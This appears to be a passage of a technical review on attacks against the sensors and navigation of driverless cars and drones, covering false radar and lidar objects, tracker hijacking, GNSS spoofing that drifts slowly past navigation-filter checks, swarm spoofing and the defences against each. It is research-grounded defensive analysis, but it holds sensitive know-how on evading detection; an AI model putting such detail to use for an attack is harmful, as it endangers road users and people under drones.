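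*Tracking* links detections of the same object from one frame to the next and discards detections that do not last. With the recommended settings for a camera running at 30 frames a second, the software starts a track after detecting an object for 6 frames, or 0.2 seconds (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*). If an attack works in 90 per cent of frames, independently each time, it has about a 53 per cent chance of lasting through any given 6 frames. The attacker can try again after a failure, so this filter removes flickering errors but only briefly delays a persistent attacker. A false car that jumps about is less likely to pass the filter, because each detection must be near the position the tracker predicts.

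*Prediction* extends the track into the future and can make a distant error urgent. If a false car in the next lane drifts sideways at 1.5 metres per second, the software may predict that it will cut in within about two seconds and brake immediately. Zhang and colleagues describe this attack for lidar, where false objects at close range are hard to produce. It should also work on radar if the attacker can control direction. The attack requires high continuity, and real software can be less sensitive to it than a research model. Apollo, an open-source driving program from Baidu, smooths an object's path before prediction and may not predict the path of a slow object.

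*Planning* acts on the error only if the false car is in the way, and the action depends on the surroundings. In the Apollo tests by Sun and colleagues, a false obstacle 13 metres ahead kept a stopped car from moving when the light turned green. If the obstacle was more than 15 metres away and there was a second lane, Apollo drove around it. At 30 miles per hour, it slowed for an approaching false obstacle and then changed lanes.

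Apollo also selected emergency braking at 50 kilometres per hour for a false obstacle 27 metres ahead. Sun and colleagues note that the car would cover that distance in 1.94 seconds, less than an average driver's reaction time of 2.3 seconds. But software reacts faster, and with a delay of 0.3 seconds the car could stop in time by braking at about 4.2 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of the limit on a dry road. Human reaction time matters more for the driver behind. Komissarov and Wool wrote that the braking car they faked would "probably" trigger an emergency stop, but they had no driving software to test this.

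### From a hidden car to a collision

An attack that hides an obstacle leads to a collision only if every sensor that could detect the obstacle fails for long enough. Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, simulated a jammed radar in a car with automatic emergency braking. The car drove at 25 kilometres per hour towards a pedestrian who stepped out from behind parked vehicles. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian only at almost zero distance and hit them. When the software also used the camera's detections, the car stopped safely.

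This simple kind of fusion pools the detections of both sensors, so one can still detect objects when the other cannot. It would presumably also accept a false object, because the camera does not have to confirm it.

Tracking protects much better against an attack that starts hiding a car after the software has begun tracking it than against one that starts earlier. With the settings that Jia and colleagues describe, the software keeps a track for 60 frames, or 2 seconds, after the last detection. An attacker therefore has to hide the car for 60 frames in a row to erase its track. If each frame is independent, an attack that hides the car in 98 per cent of frames has only a 30 per cent chance of doing this in any given 2 seconds, and one that hides it in 90 per cent of frames has a 0.2 per cent chance. A radar attack could therefore meet the survey's standard for high continuity and still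 fail against this tracker.

If the attack begins before the software has detected the car, the attacker only has to prevent an unbroken run of 6 detections. If an attack hides the car in 90 per cent of frames, the software would detect it in all 6 frames of a given run about once in a million. A parked car around a bend is therefore easier to hide than a car that the vehicle has followed for a minute.

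The real echo grows stronger as the vehicle gets closer, so the car ahead may reappear on the radar, but whether the vehicle can then stop in time depends on its speed. In simulations by Hunt and colleagues, the attacker's signal and the echo were equally strong at about 25 metres. If the car reappears at that distance, and the vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops within 19 metres from 50 kilometres per hour. From 100 kilometres per hour it needs 62 metres, so it hits the car at about 88 kilometres per hour.

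An attacker can also combine adding false objects with hiding real ones. In another scenario that Sun and colleagues built, a false car first made the vehicle slow down. The attackers then removed the false car and made a real, stationary obstacle appear on the radar about 4 metres to the side of its true position. Cruise control sped up towards the obstacle, and the team judged that the vehicle would have crashed.

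### How tracking can prolong an error

A tracker that keeps following an object through missed detections can also preserve false detections. Jia and colleagues exploited this with *tracker hijacking*. For a few frames, their attack replaces the camera's detection of a real car with one slightly to the side. The tracker registers the shift as movement and predicts that the car will be further over in the next frame. When the attack stops, the true detection is too far from the predicted position to match. The old track continues in the wrong direction for up to 2 seconds, and the real car has no track until the software has detected it for another 0.2 seconds.

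In tests on 20 recorded driving clips, the attack succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time with only three attacked frames, while erasing the car for three frames worked at most 25 per cent of the time. The attack's effect therefore depends less on how many frames it corrupts than on whether the false detections fit the tracker's predictions. At 100 kilometres per hour, a vehicle travels 56 metres in the 2 seconds that the false track can last.

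Nobody in these studies hijacked a radar tracker. Doppler measurements would expose a sudden false change in speed towards or away from the radar, but they reveal little about sideways movement. An attacker would still need to control direction, which mmSpoof and MadRadar cannot do.

Changing an object's type can break a track too. Zhang and colleagues altered recorded data so that a nearby car's type alternated between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker dropped the original track. The new track had too little history for a prediction, so the software stopped predicting the car's movement even though it could still detect the car.

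### The cost of trusting or ignoring a doubtful detection

A car cannot avoid every false stop without sometimes reacting too late to something real. Take a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, or 27.8 metres per second, whose radar reports a stationary object 70 metres ahead. The camera does not confirm it. Assume the same 0.5-second reaction time and 8 metres per second squared of braking as before. The stopping distance is

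d = v t + v² / (2a) = 13.9 + 48.2 = 62.1 metres

The car can therefore wait less than 0.3 seconds for more evidence. If the object is real, waiting longer has a steep price:

| Response to the detection | Impact speed if the object is real |
|---|---|
| Brake at once | No impact |
| Wait 0.5 seconds for confirmation | 35 km/h |
| Wait 1 second | 64 km/h |
| Ignore it | 100 km/h |

If the object is false, the main danger is a rear-end collision. Suppose another car follows with a gap of 1 second, or 27.8 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. It hits the car in front at a relative speed of 43 kilometres per hour. With a gap of 2 seconds, it stops in time. Hard braking for a false object may therefore be only unpleasant on an empty road but dangerous in dense traffic.

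Gentle braking during the wait is often better than braking fully or not braking at all. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared for that half-second and then brakes fully, it hits a real object at 11 kilometres per hour instead of 35. If the object is false, the car has lost only about 5 kilometres per hour.

More generally, let M be the cost of missing a real obstacle, F the cost of braking for a false one, and p the probability that the obstacle is real. Braking has the lower expected cost when

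p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real obstacle is 20 times as harmful as stopping for a false one, the car should brake whenever the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds about 5 per cent. If a vehicle close behind makes a false stop half as harmful as a miss, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. A lower threshold makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car with false objects but harder to make it ignore real ones. An attacker can also distort the probability estimate, because software that learned from ordinary traffic will overestimate the chance that a well-made false car is real.

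Shimizu and colleagues found the same trade-off in the tracker. They compared a rule that confirms an object after 2 detections in 2 frames with one that needs 9 in 12. Under jamming, the quicker rule led to fewer crashes but sometimes caused braking too soon. If random noise produces a detection in 10 per cent of frames, the quicker rule accepts it 1 per cent of the time and the slower rule less than once in a million. A steady false signal passes both rules, and at 20 frames a second the slower rule delays it by only about a third of a second. The slower rule also delays the response to every real obstacle by at least as much.

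### When a drone acts on a false distance

A drone's obstacle avoidance can turn a wrong distance into a flight error in fewer steps, because drone software usually doesn't track other objects or predict their movement. Zhang and colleagues trace two attacks on obstacle avoidance that uses cameras to estimate distance. In one, strong light distorts the image, and the vehicle brakes or drifts. In the other, a physical object causes a false distance estimate, which leads to braking or a collision. Neither attack involves radar, but a planner that uses only the distance would respond the same way to a false radar range.

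A drone flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second slows down by tilting backwards, and a tilt of 30 degrees gives a deceleration of about 5.7 metres per second squared. It needs 8.8 metres to stop, plus the 2 metres it travels during a 0.2-second delay. If it begins to respond when the measured distance falls to 15 metres, it stops about 4 metres from the wall. If an attack adds 10 metres to every measurement, the drone begins to respond 5 metres from the wall and hits it at about 8 metres per second. A radar attacker would also have to suppress the wall's own echo, or the drone would still detect the wall at its true distance.

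If the attack instead subtracts 10 metres, the drone stops 14 metres from the wall and hovers. That is usually safer than a car stopping on a motorway, since nobody is following close behind. But hovering uses up the battery, and a false obstacle that persists could block the drone's route or its landing place.

### Tests with the driving software in control

Only a few tests follow an attack through to the vehicle's movement. In these *closed-loop* tests, the software's decisions change what its sensors measure next. Most take place in simulation.

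In the most realistic physical test, reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) were the first to spoof the lidar of a vehicle controlled by driving software. Running the open-source driving program Autoware, the vehicle crashed into a mock car that the attack had hidden. According to the project's web page, the vehicle was moving at 5 kilometres per hour, at night on a private road.

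In a separate test at 60 kilometres per hour, the attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which the team gives as the vehicle's braking distance. Stopping within 20 metres from that speed requires a deceleration of almost 7 metres per second squared, even with no reaction time, so a real vehicle would probably already have been too close to stop. None of the eight earlier physical lidar studies that Sato and colleagues list attacked a vehicle under software control or went faster than 5 kilometres per hour.

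Safety explains much of this gap. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which used mirrors to deceive lidar, kept its road tests to low speeds and left false braking on highways for later work. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, avoided the danger by using small robot cars. These cars had only a camera, and the attacker had access to their software.

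| Test | Attacked sensor | What the software controlled | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimizu and colleagues | Radar | Simulated emergency braking | 25 km/h |
| Wang and colleagues | Camera | Simulated car | 40–56 km/h |
| Sun and colleagues | Radar | Nothing; Apollo made decisions that the real car did not carry out | About 16 km/h |
| Sato and colleagues | Lidar | Real vehicle | 5 km/h |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Camera | Small robot cars | 4–7 km/h |

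None of these tests combines a radar attack with a real car that acts on the result. Among the radar studies, the one by Sun and colleagues comes closest, but they gave Apollo only the radar's detections, although the test car also had cameras and lidar. Khan and colleagues found a bias towards short evaluations across the wider field.

### End-to-end driving networks

In end-to-end networks, which the survey by Zhang and colleagues leaves out, an error does not have to pass through an explicit tracker that discards brief detections.

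*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA. The attacks blurred the camera images, added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, or made small digital changes that produce ghost objects. The other sensors kept working normally. In the worst case the driving score fell by 99 per cent, and intermittent attacks were enough to cause catastrophic failures. Evidently, neither the intact data from the other sensors nor the undisturbed frames between attacks protected the networks.

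The score is a weak measure of how dangerous the failures were. It multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that stops after 1 per cent of the route without hitting anything scores about the same as one that finishes after nine such collisions. The main results also come from a single simulated route of 1,130 metres. Sahu and colleagues did not attack radar, so their study does not show whether a false radar object would have a similar effect on an end-to-end network that uses radar.

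## How false satellite signals mislead drones

A drone that miscalculates its position can crash even if it detects every obstacle correctly. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), most small drones rely on satellite navigation alone to follow a route, stay out of forbidden airspace and return home. Jamming prevents such a drone from determining its position, while spoofing causes it to calculate a wrong one. Flight software can usually reject a false position that jumps, but it may accept one that drifts slowly. Most newer defences therefore compare the satellite position with an independent source.

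### From travel times to a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of transmission. The receiver records when the signal arrives and converts the travel time into a distance. One distance puts the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite, and three spheres are enough to fix a point. But Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) explain in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* that the receiver needs a fourth satellite to correct its own clock. A clock error of a millionth of a second adds 300 metres to every distance.

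Because it includes this clock error, the measured distance has the name *pseudorange*:

ρ_i = |s_i − x| + c b

Here s_i is the position of satellite i, x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The three coordinates of x and the clock error b are unknown, so the receiver needs four equations, one from each of four satellites.

A spoofer can change the result by delaying the satellites' signals, without altering the messages they carry. Equal delays change only b, while unequal delays also change x.

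### Why the signals are easy to overpower

Satellite signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Thermal noise is roughly 80 times stronger in a receiver that takes in 2 megahertz of spectrum. The receiver can still find the signal because each satellite repeats a known code. The receiver multiplies its input by its own copy of the code and adds up the results, so the satellite signal accumulates while the noise largely cancels out.

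A weak jammer can disrupt this process. Zeng and colleagues cite a range of 30 kilometres for a 1-watt jammer. At that distance in free space, the jammer's signal would still be about 2,500 times as strong as the satellite's. Hills and buildings shield many receivers on the ground, but a flying drone often has a clear line of sight to the jammer.

Anyone with suitable equipment can imitate civilian satellite signals because their codes and message formats are public. A false signal needs to be only slightly stronger than the real one for the receiver to lock onto it. Some spoofers first make the receiver lose the real signals, which causes a noticeable interruption. Others align their signals with the real ones and take over gradually.

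### No position or a wrong one

A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, but it may still produce valid positions some of the time. In one test that Zeng and colleagues cite, a receiver did so 16 per cent of the time when the jamming was about 3 million times as strong as the satellite signal.

A spoofed receiver reports false positions, so the autopilot corrects errors that don't exist. If a hovering drone's reported position drifts 5 metres north, the autopilot flies it 5 metres south to compensate. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) simulated a drone that moved 5.62 metres while its telemetry showed no movement.

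Both kinds of attack happen outside research, unlike the radar attacks described earlier. Zeng and colleagues report that wide-area GPS spoofing in the war in Ukraine gave Russian drones incorrect positions. In the first half of 2024, civil aviation reported more than 1,600 cases of satellite-navigation interference in the Baltic region. Researchers had captured and steered an unmanned aircraft in a field demonstration by 2014.

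### How the navigation filter tests each position

Between satellite updates, a drone's navigation filter uses the measured acceleration to predict the drone's position and velocity. When a new satellite position arrives, the filter computes the *innovation*, the difference between the new measurement and the predicted value. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, gives the standard equations:

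y = z − H x̂

S = H P Hᵀ + R

D = yᵀ S⁻¹ y

The satellite measurement is z, the predicted state is x̂, and H extracts the position from that state. P is the uncertainty in the filter's prediction and R is the expected measurement noise. Together they give S, the expected variance of the innovation y. The test value D is large when y is large relative to S. If D is below the threshold, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement.

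The threshold can't be very tight. For a three-dimensional position with normally distributed errors, a threshold of 7.81 would reject 5 per cent of genuine measurements, or one every four seconds on average at five updates a second.

PX4 expresses the test as a ratio and ignores a measurement if the ratio exceeds 1, according to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025). It treats prolonged rejection as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor. In one dimension, with a limit of g standard deviations, such a ratio is

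r = y² / (g² S)

With a prediction variance of 1 square metre and a measurement variance of 3, the innovation variance S is 4 square metres. If the limit is 5 standard deviations, the filter accepts any innovation up to 10 metres.

If the spoofer suddenly moves the position by 30 metres, r is 900 / 100 = 9, and the filter rejects the measurement. If the spoofer moves the position by 20 centimetres a second, each update adds only 4 centimetres. In a simple filter that corrects only position, each accepted measurement moves the estimate a quarter of the way towards the false value (the prediction variance divided by S is 1/4). The innovation settles at 4 / 0.25 = 16 centimetres, and r stays below 0.0003. After 150 seconds, the filter has accepted almost the whole 30-metre error.

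Zeng and colleagues describe vehicle tests on real equipment in which spoofing designed to pass such checks moved the position by 157 metres in 100 seconds.

### An attack tuned to a learned navigation policy

Panda's November 2026 study shows how much damage a drone could suffer from spoofing that passes the innovation test. It simulates a drone flying to a goal among moving obstacles. A neural network, trained over 6,000 practice flights, computes a velocity command from the drone's estimated position and velocity, the direction of the goal and the relative position of the nearest obstacle. A conventional controller carries out the command.

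The attack adds a limited error to each satellite position, whose size and direction depend on the flight so far. Panda used an automated search to find the attacks that did the most harm to the mission while triggering the innovation test only slightly more often than normal flight does.

Without an attack, the drone reached its goal about 98 per cent of the time, and the median collision rate was 2 per cent. Under the two most effective attacks, success fell to 28–29 per cent and the median collision rate rose to 70–72 per cent. Simpler attacks, such as a regular oscillation, reduced success to 45–67 per cent.

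Panda measured detection with a score called AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked sample as more suspicious than a random normal one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Detectors that scored nearly 1.0 against the oscillating attacks, including one that adds up small deviations over time, scored only 0.50–0.56 against the optimised ones. Two neural networks that monitored the drone's estimated flight path raised an alarm in only 10–15 per cent of the attacked flights.

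The attacker has large advantages in this study. The search could repeatedly test attacks against a trained network that never changed, and the simulation altered the drone's position reading directly instead of sending a radio signal. A real spoofer would also have to track the drone closely enough to choose the right error at each update.

The collision figures also depend on how the drone locates obstacles. The simulation subtracts the drone's estimated position from the obstacle's position, so an error of 2 metres in that estimate shifts the obstacle by 2 metres in the network's input. A drone that measured the distance to obstacles directly with a camera or radar would avoid this error, though it might still head for the wrong place.

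Panda also proves that, under certain conditions, there is always some small error that passes the innovation test and makes the expected outcome worse. The proof doesn't show how much worse, so the evidence for severe damage comes from the simulations.

Monitoring the navigation network may help detect spoofing. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) looked for sudden changes in a second network's running estimate of how well the flight would go. This method detected slow-drift spoofing more accurately than conventional satellite-navigation detectors. An attacker who accounted for the new detector when searching for an attack might still evade it.

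### How long inertial sensors can take over

A drone that rejects its satellite position can navigate by inertial sensors for a short time. Position comes from adding up acceleration twice, so a constant accelerometer error a produces a position error that grows with the square of time:

error = ½ a t²

An uncorrected accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, makes the position wrong by 0.5 metres after 10 seconds, 18 metres after 60 seconds and 450 metres after 5 minutes. The filter can estimate and remove much of the accelerometer error while satellite navigation works, but some of it remains and changes with temperature and vibration.

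Small errors in the drone's estimated tilt have the same effect, because the filter counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration. A tilt error of 0.06 degrees is equivalent to the accelerometer error in the example. If a gyroscope error makes the tilt estimate drift by 0.01 degrees a second and nothing corrects it, the position error reaches about 62 metres after a minute.

Inertial drift also weakens the innovation test. As P, the uncertainty in the filter's prediction, grows, the test accepts larger innovations. In the earlier example, the 30-metre jump would pass once the prediction's standard deviation reached about 5.7 metres. If that uncertainty grew at the same rate as the accelerometer error, this would take about 34 seconds. A drone that has rejected a false position therefore soon needs another source of position, or a rule against accepting the same signal later.

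### Finding position with cameras and terrain

*Visual odometry* estimates movement by following features on the ground from one camera image to the next. If a drone is 50 metres up and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20-pixel shift in a stone's position means the drone has moved 1 metre. The calculation uses the drone's height, so a 10 per cent error in height causes a 10 per cent error in distance.

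Visual odometry drifts much more slowly than inertial navigation because its error grows roughly with distance travelled. A 1 per cent error is 10 metres over a kilometre. Visual odometry can replace satellite navigation, and it can also reveal spoofing, but only if the false signals shift the drone's apparent position faster than visual odometry itself drifts. For a drone flying at 10 metres per second, a 1 per cent error is a drift of 0.1 metres per second, so a slower false shift could go undetected.

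*Map matching* compares the camera image with stored aerial images or known landmarks. A successful match gives an absolute position, which removes the accumulated drift. *Terrain matching* compares the height of the ground below with an elevation map. The drone calculates this height by subtracting its height above the ground from its altitude above sea level. A single height fits many places on the map, but a series of heights along the route may fit only one.

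| Condition | Visual odometry | Map matching | Terrain matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Fails without lights or an infrared camera | Fails, or needs images that match the night view | Little effect |
| Open water | Waves and reflections look like movement | No fixed landmarks | No change in height to match |
| Repetitive ground, such as crop rows | Can follow the wrong feature | Can match the wrong place | Similar slopes, or flat ground, fit several places |
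| Seasonal change | Little effect, since the images are a fraction of a second apart | Snow, fallen leaves or a harvest can change the scene | Usually little effect, apart from deep snow or tree cover |

A drone can combine these methods, but all three fail over dark water. The radar-based odometry described earlier works in the dark and could help over land. Zeng and colleagues regard inertial and visual navigation as short-term support and call satellite navigation the only viable source of precise absolute position over long periods. That claim may be too strong for a drone with a good map in daylight, but it seems right for one that has to fly anywhere at any time.

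Map matching can fail quickly at the edge of its coverage. In Park and Yoo's simulation, a downward-facing camera found a drone's position from five coloured landmarks at known places. The error was 4–7 centimetres within an area of about 4 metres, but grew sharply beyond it.

### Moving a whole swarm without changing its shape

Drones that fly together can also check their positions by using radio to measure the distances between them and comparing these with the distances their satellite positions imply. If a spoofer shifts only one drone's satellite position, the two sets of distances no longer agree.

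Park and Yoo's August 2026 paper examines an attack that this comparison can't detect. If the spoofer adds the same offset c to every drone's position, the difference between any two positions stays the same:

(z_i + c) − (z_j + c) = z_i − z_j

A check that uses only relative positions and distances therefore has nothing to detect, however accurate the measurements are.

In a test of eight simulated drones running ArduPilot's flight software, the false positions drifted by 20 centimetres a second until all eight drones were about 10 metres off course. None of ArduPilot's built-in alarms went off in 20 runs. In a separate simulation, a check on the distances between drones scored 0.48–0.56, close to chance. A more elaborate check flagged 1 attack in 60, a rate lower than its intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

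The innovations did contain evidence of the attack. The team later ran a purpose-built monitor on them, and it detected the drift in all 20 runs at every speed tested, down to 2 centimetres a second. It also raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 normal runs. A steady drift leaves small innovations that tend to point in the same direction, and a monitor can add these up even if each one passes the filter's test. Panda's attacks were probably harder to detect because the search favoured errors that left the innovations looking normal.

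An alarm alone doesn't give the drones their true positions. Park and Yoo's solution is to give some of them an *anchor*, a source of absolute position that doesn't use satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. The anchor may drift too, which limits what it can detect. Suppose the anchor drifts at speed γ in the same direction as the attack, the attack starts at time t_s and moves the position at speed v, and the flight ends at time T. The final difference between the satellite and anchor positions is

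v (T − t_s) − γT

In normal flight, the anchor's drift alone can produce a difference of γT. The attack is detectable only if it produces a larger one, which requires

v > 2γ / (1 − t_s/T)

In an 80-second flight with an attack that starts after 20 seconds, the detection limit is 2.67 times the anchor's drift speed. In the simulations, it was 2.66 times that speed, plus 1.3 centimetres a second because of random noise. If the anchor drifts at 1 centimetre a second, the combined limit is about 4 centimetres a second, and an attack just below it could move the drones 2.4 metres in the remaining minute. This limit applies to a steady drift and to the detector in the paper. An attack that starts slowly and speeds up later took 5.7 times as long to detect.

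Anchors also let the swarm recover its true position. The measured distances between drones determine the formation's shape, and at least three trusted anchors, not in a straight line, fix its location and orientation. In the test with eight drones, four had anchors. The other four recovered their positions with a median error of 0.39 metres, compared with about 10.1 metres for the satellite positions. In a separate test, the method still worked when a quarter of the anchors gave false positions, with an error of 0.31 metres, but the error rose to 2.27 metres when half did.

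All of these tests were simulations, and the larger ones assumed that an attacker could give every drone exactly the same offset, which is much harder with real transmitters.

### Detecting transmitters that are too close

The most realistic attack of this kind is GNSS-WASP, which Tibaldo and colleagues published in 2025 and tested with a hardware prototype. It places one transmitter for each satellite a few kilometres from the swarm and keeps the formation nearly intact. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, November 2026), shows that the transmitters can be detected because they are so close to the swarm.

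(The two papers differ on what a single transmitter can do. The August paper says that it can preserve a formation of up to nine drones exactly, while the November paper says that all the drones would compute nearly the same position, so the formation would appear to collapse.)

A signal from a satellite is almost perfectly flat when it reaches the swarm, because the satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away. A signal from a nearby transmitter is noticeably curved. A drone at a distance q to the side of the swarm's centre receives it later, by an extra path of about

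q² / (2d)

where d is the distance to the transmitter. For a swarm 90 metres wide and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, the extra path is 45² / 10,000, or about 20 centimetres, at the edge of the swarm. For a real satellite it is less than a tenth of a millimetre. The attacker can delay the whole signal, but this adds the same amount for every drone and leaves the curve unchanged.

Twenty centimetres is less than the 30 centimetres of random error the study assumes in each pseudorange, so the test combines readings from 16 drones and up to 8 satellites over 10 seconds. It also has to allow for unknown errors in each drone's clock, which hide most of the evidence.

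A coordinated turn helps detection because drones on opposite sides of the formation then move at different velocities, so the curved signal produces different Doppler shifts across the swarm. The table shows how often the test detected GNSS-WASP transmitters 5 kilometres away. Its ranges cover two times of day when the satellites were in different positions.

| Flight | Share of 10-second windows with an alarm |
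|---|---|
| Straight | 13–60% |
| Turn at 5 degrees a second, ordinary Doppler measurements | 47–86% |
| Same turn, Doppler measurements ten times as precise | 100% |

The countermeasure that came with GNSS-WASP detected at most 5 per cent on the same data. Park and Yoo set their own false-alarm rate at 1 in 512 windows, or about 0.7 false alarms per hour of flight.

Making the false position drift slowly doesn't evade this test, because the curve depends on where the transmitters are, not on how far they have moved the swarm. When the false position drifted at 1 metre a second, a turning swarm with precise Doppler measurements raised an alarm after 1.5 seconds.

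An attacker can avoid detection by moving the transmitters farther away, but the distance needed grows with the square of the swarm's width. For straight flight, the test detects fewer than half of the windows beyond 3.4–5.6 kilometres if the swarm is 90 metres wide, and beyond 42–65 kilometres if it is 300 metres wide. The method does not help a drone flying alone, and an attacker who knows about it has more freedom to adapt against four drones than against 16.

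Certain ground-based antenna arrays can also evade the test if all the drones fly at the same height. The test always detected these arrays when the drones' heights varied by 1 metre up or down, but almost never when they varied by 0.3 metres.

The biggest uncertainty is the receiver noise. The main results assume that errors change randomly from one second to the next. When the errors lasted 2 seconds or more, detection fell to 12 per cent or less in straight flight, but was still 100 per cent in a turn with precise Doppler. Park and Yoo haven't measured this noise on small drone receivers, and they didn't use real radio signals. Their test also can't recover the swarm's true position, so the drones would still need anchors.

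### Galileo's message authentication

Galileo, the European satellite system, lets civilian receivers check that a navigation message is genuine. Its free service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational in July 2025. Each message comes with a short code, or tag, that depends on the message and on a secret key. The satellites reveal the key later, and the receiver then verifies it, recomputes the tag and checks that it matches the one received. A spoofer who changes the message doesn't have the key in time to compute the right tag, and with the minimum of 40 bits, a random guess has about a 1 in a trillion chance of being correct.

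The European Space Agency (ESA) says that many receivers need only a software update to use Galileo OSNMA. By July 2026, manufacturers were building it into commercial products, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

The authentication service verifies the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. A spoofer can therefore record a genuine signal and replay it with a delay, making the calculated distance wrong even though the message and its authentication tag are still valid. Receivers also get newly authenticated data only every 30 seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres.

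The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) says that the service doesn't guarantee a genuine position, and it rules out safety-critical use unless approved additional systems support it. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, is less cautious in *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, describing Galileo as the first system to offer civilian users worldwide protection from spoofing. That claim is accurate for false messages but overstates the protection against replayed ones.

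Two planned Galileo services will also authenticate the signals that receivers use to measure distance, though not in real time. None of these services prevents jamming.

### Checking direction and signal strength

An array of several antennas can detect a single spoofer by measuring the direction of each signal, because the spoofer's signals all come from one place while real satellites are spread across the sky. The array can also reduce its sensitivity towards a jammer, which makes it one of the few defences that keep satellite navigation working during an attack.

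Size is the main obstacle to using antenna arrays on drones. Antennas in an array usually sit about half a wavelength apart, or 9.5 centimetres for the main GPS signal, and each needs its own electronics. Large military drones such as the US Gray Eagle carry arrays, but Sharifi and colleagues consider arrays unsuitable for small drones. An array can also block only a limited number of jammers at once. GNSS-WASP would be difficult for an array to detect because each transmitter is in nearly the same direction as the satellite it imitates.

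A drone with a single antenna can get some information about the direction of signals by tilting. In *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations*, Li, Villa and colleagues (2025) held a receiver flat and then tilted it 45 degrees to each side. As it moved from left to right, the signals from satellites on one side of the sky grew stronger and those on the other side grew weaker. Signals from a satellite simulator didn't show this pattern.

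The experiment is weak evidence that the method would work in flight. The team reports feeding the simulated signals directly into the receiver by cable, but attributes the results to the angle between the receiver's antenna and a spoofing antenna. With a cable, tilting the antenna should have made no difference. The team also used foam blocks instead of a moving aircraft and gave no false-alarm rate. Reflections from buildings could disturb the pattern in genuine signals, and several spoofing transmitters in different directions could imitate it.

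### Why false positions affect cars differently

Unlike a typical drone, a driverless car can use its cameras and lidar to check its satellite position against its map. It also measures the distance travelled from its wheels, so it doesn't have to calculate movement from acceleration alone. If the wheel measurement is wrong by 1 per cent, the estimated position of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour is off by about 8 metres after a minute. Most of that error is along the road, and the cameras can still keep the car in its lane.

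But a car has less room for error. A false shift of 2 metres may hardly matter to a drone over open fields, but it can put a car in the next lane. Cars are also more vulnerable when satellite signals return after a gap. Zeng and colleagues describe a spoofing method by Chang and colleagues in which the attacker waits for moments such as a vehicle leaving a tunnel, when it needs a new satellite position to correct its accumulated error. Timing the attack this way raised the success rate from below 40 per cent to about 75 per cent. A car that matches lidar data to a map inside the tunnel would have less error to correct on leaving and would be better able to reject the false position.

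## What drones do when the control link is jammed

When a drone loses contact with its operator, its own software has to finish or end the flight. Most small drones follow a simple rule set before take-off, such as flying home. The rule often works when a radio fails by accident, but it is much less reliable against a jammer that also blocks satellite navigation, because a drone can't fly home if it can't determine its position. In Ukraine, jamming has led both armies to use cameras and neural networks to steer the last part of a flight, and in a few reported cases to let software choose what to attack.

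### Four links and what each one carries

A drone may depend on four separate links. Small drones usually receive commands at 2.4 or 5.8 gigahertz, according to Sharifi and colleagues, and often return video and status reports in the same bands. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) also lists mobile networks and satellites for long distances, and direct networks between drones.

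| Link | What it carries | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator commands | Steering, changes of route, orders to stop | The operator can no longer correct or end the flight |
| Returned video and status | Camera view, position, battery level | The operator can send commands but cannot see their effect |
| Traffic management | The drone's identity and position; airspace restrictions | Others lose track of the drone, and it misses new restrictions |
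| Swarm messages | Positions and tasks of nearby drones | The drones cannot compare positions or share out work |

Traffic management for small drones is still partly in the planning stage. Rout and Kumar note that authorities sometimes close airspace at short notice, for example around a large crowd, and have few ways to make drones comply. A drone that lost its link before the closure was announced would not receive the notice and would fly on.

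Commands and video can fail separately, because a jammer affects receivers, and the two receivers are in different places. The drone receives the commands and the operator receives the video. In open air, with similar antennas, the jammer's strength relative to the wanted signal is

J / S = (P_j / P_s) × (d_s / d_j)²

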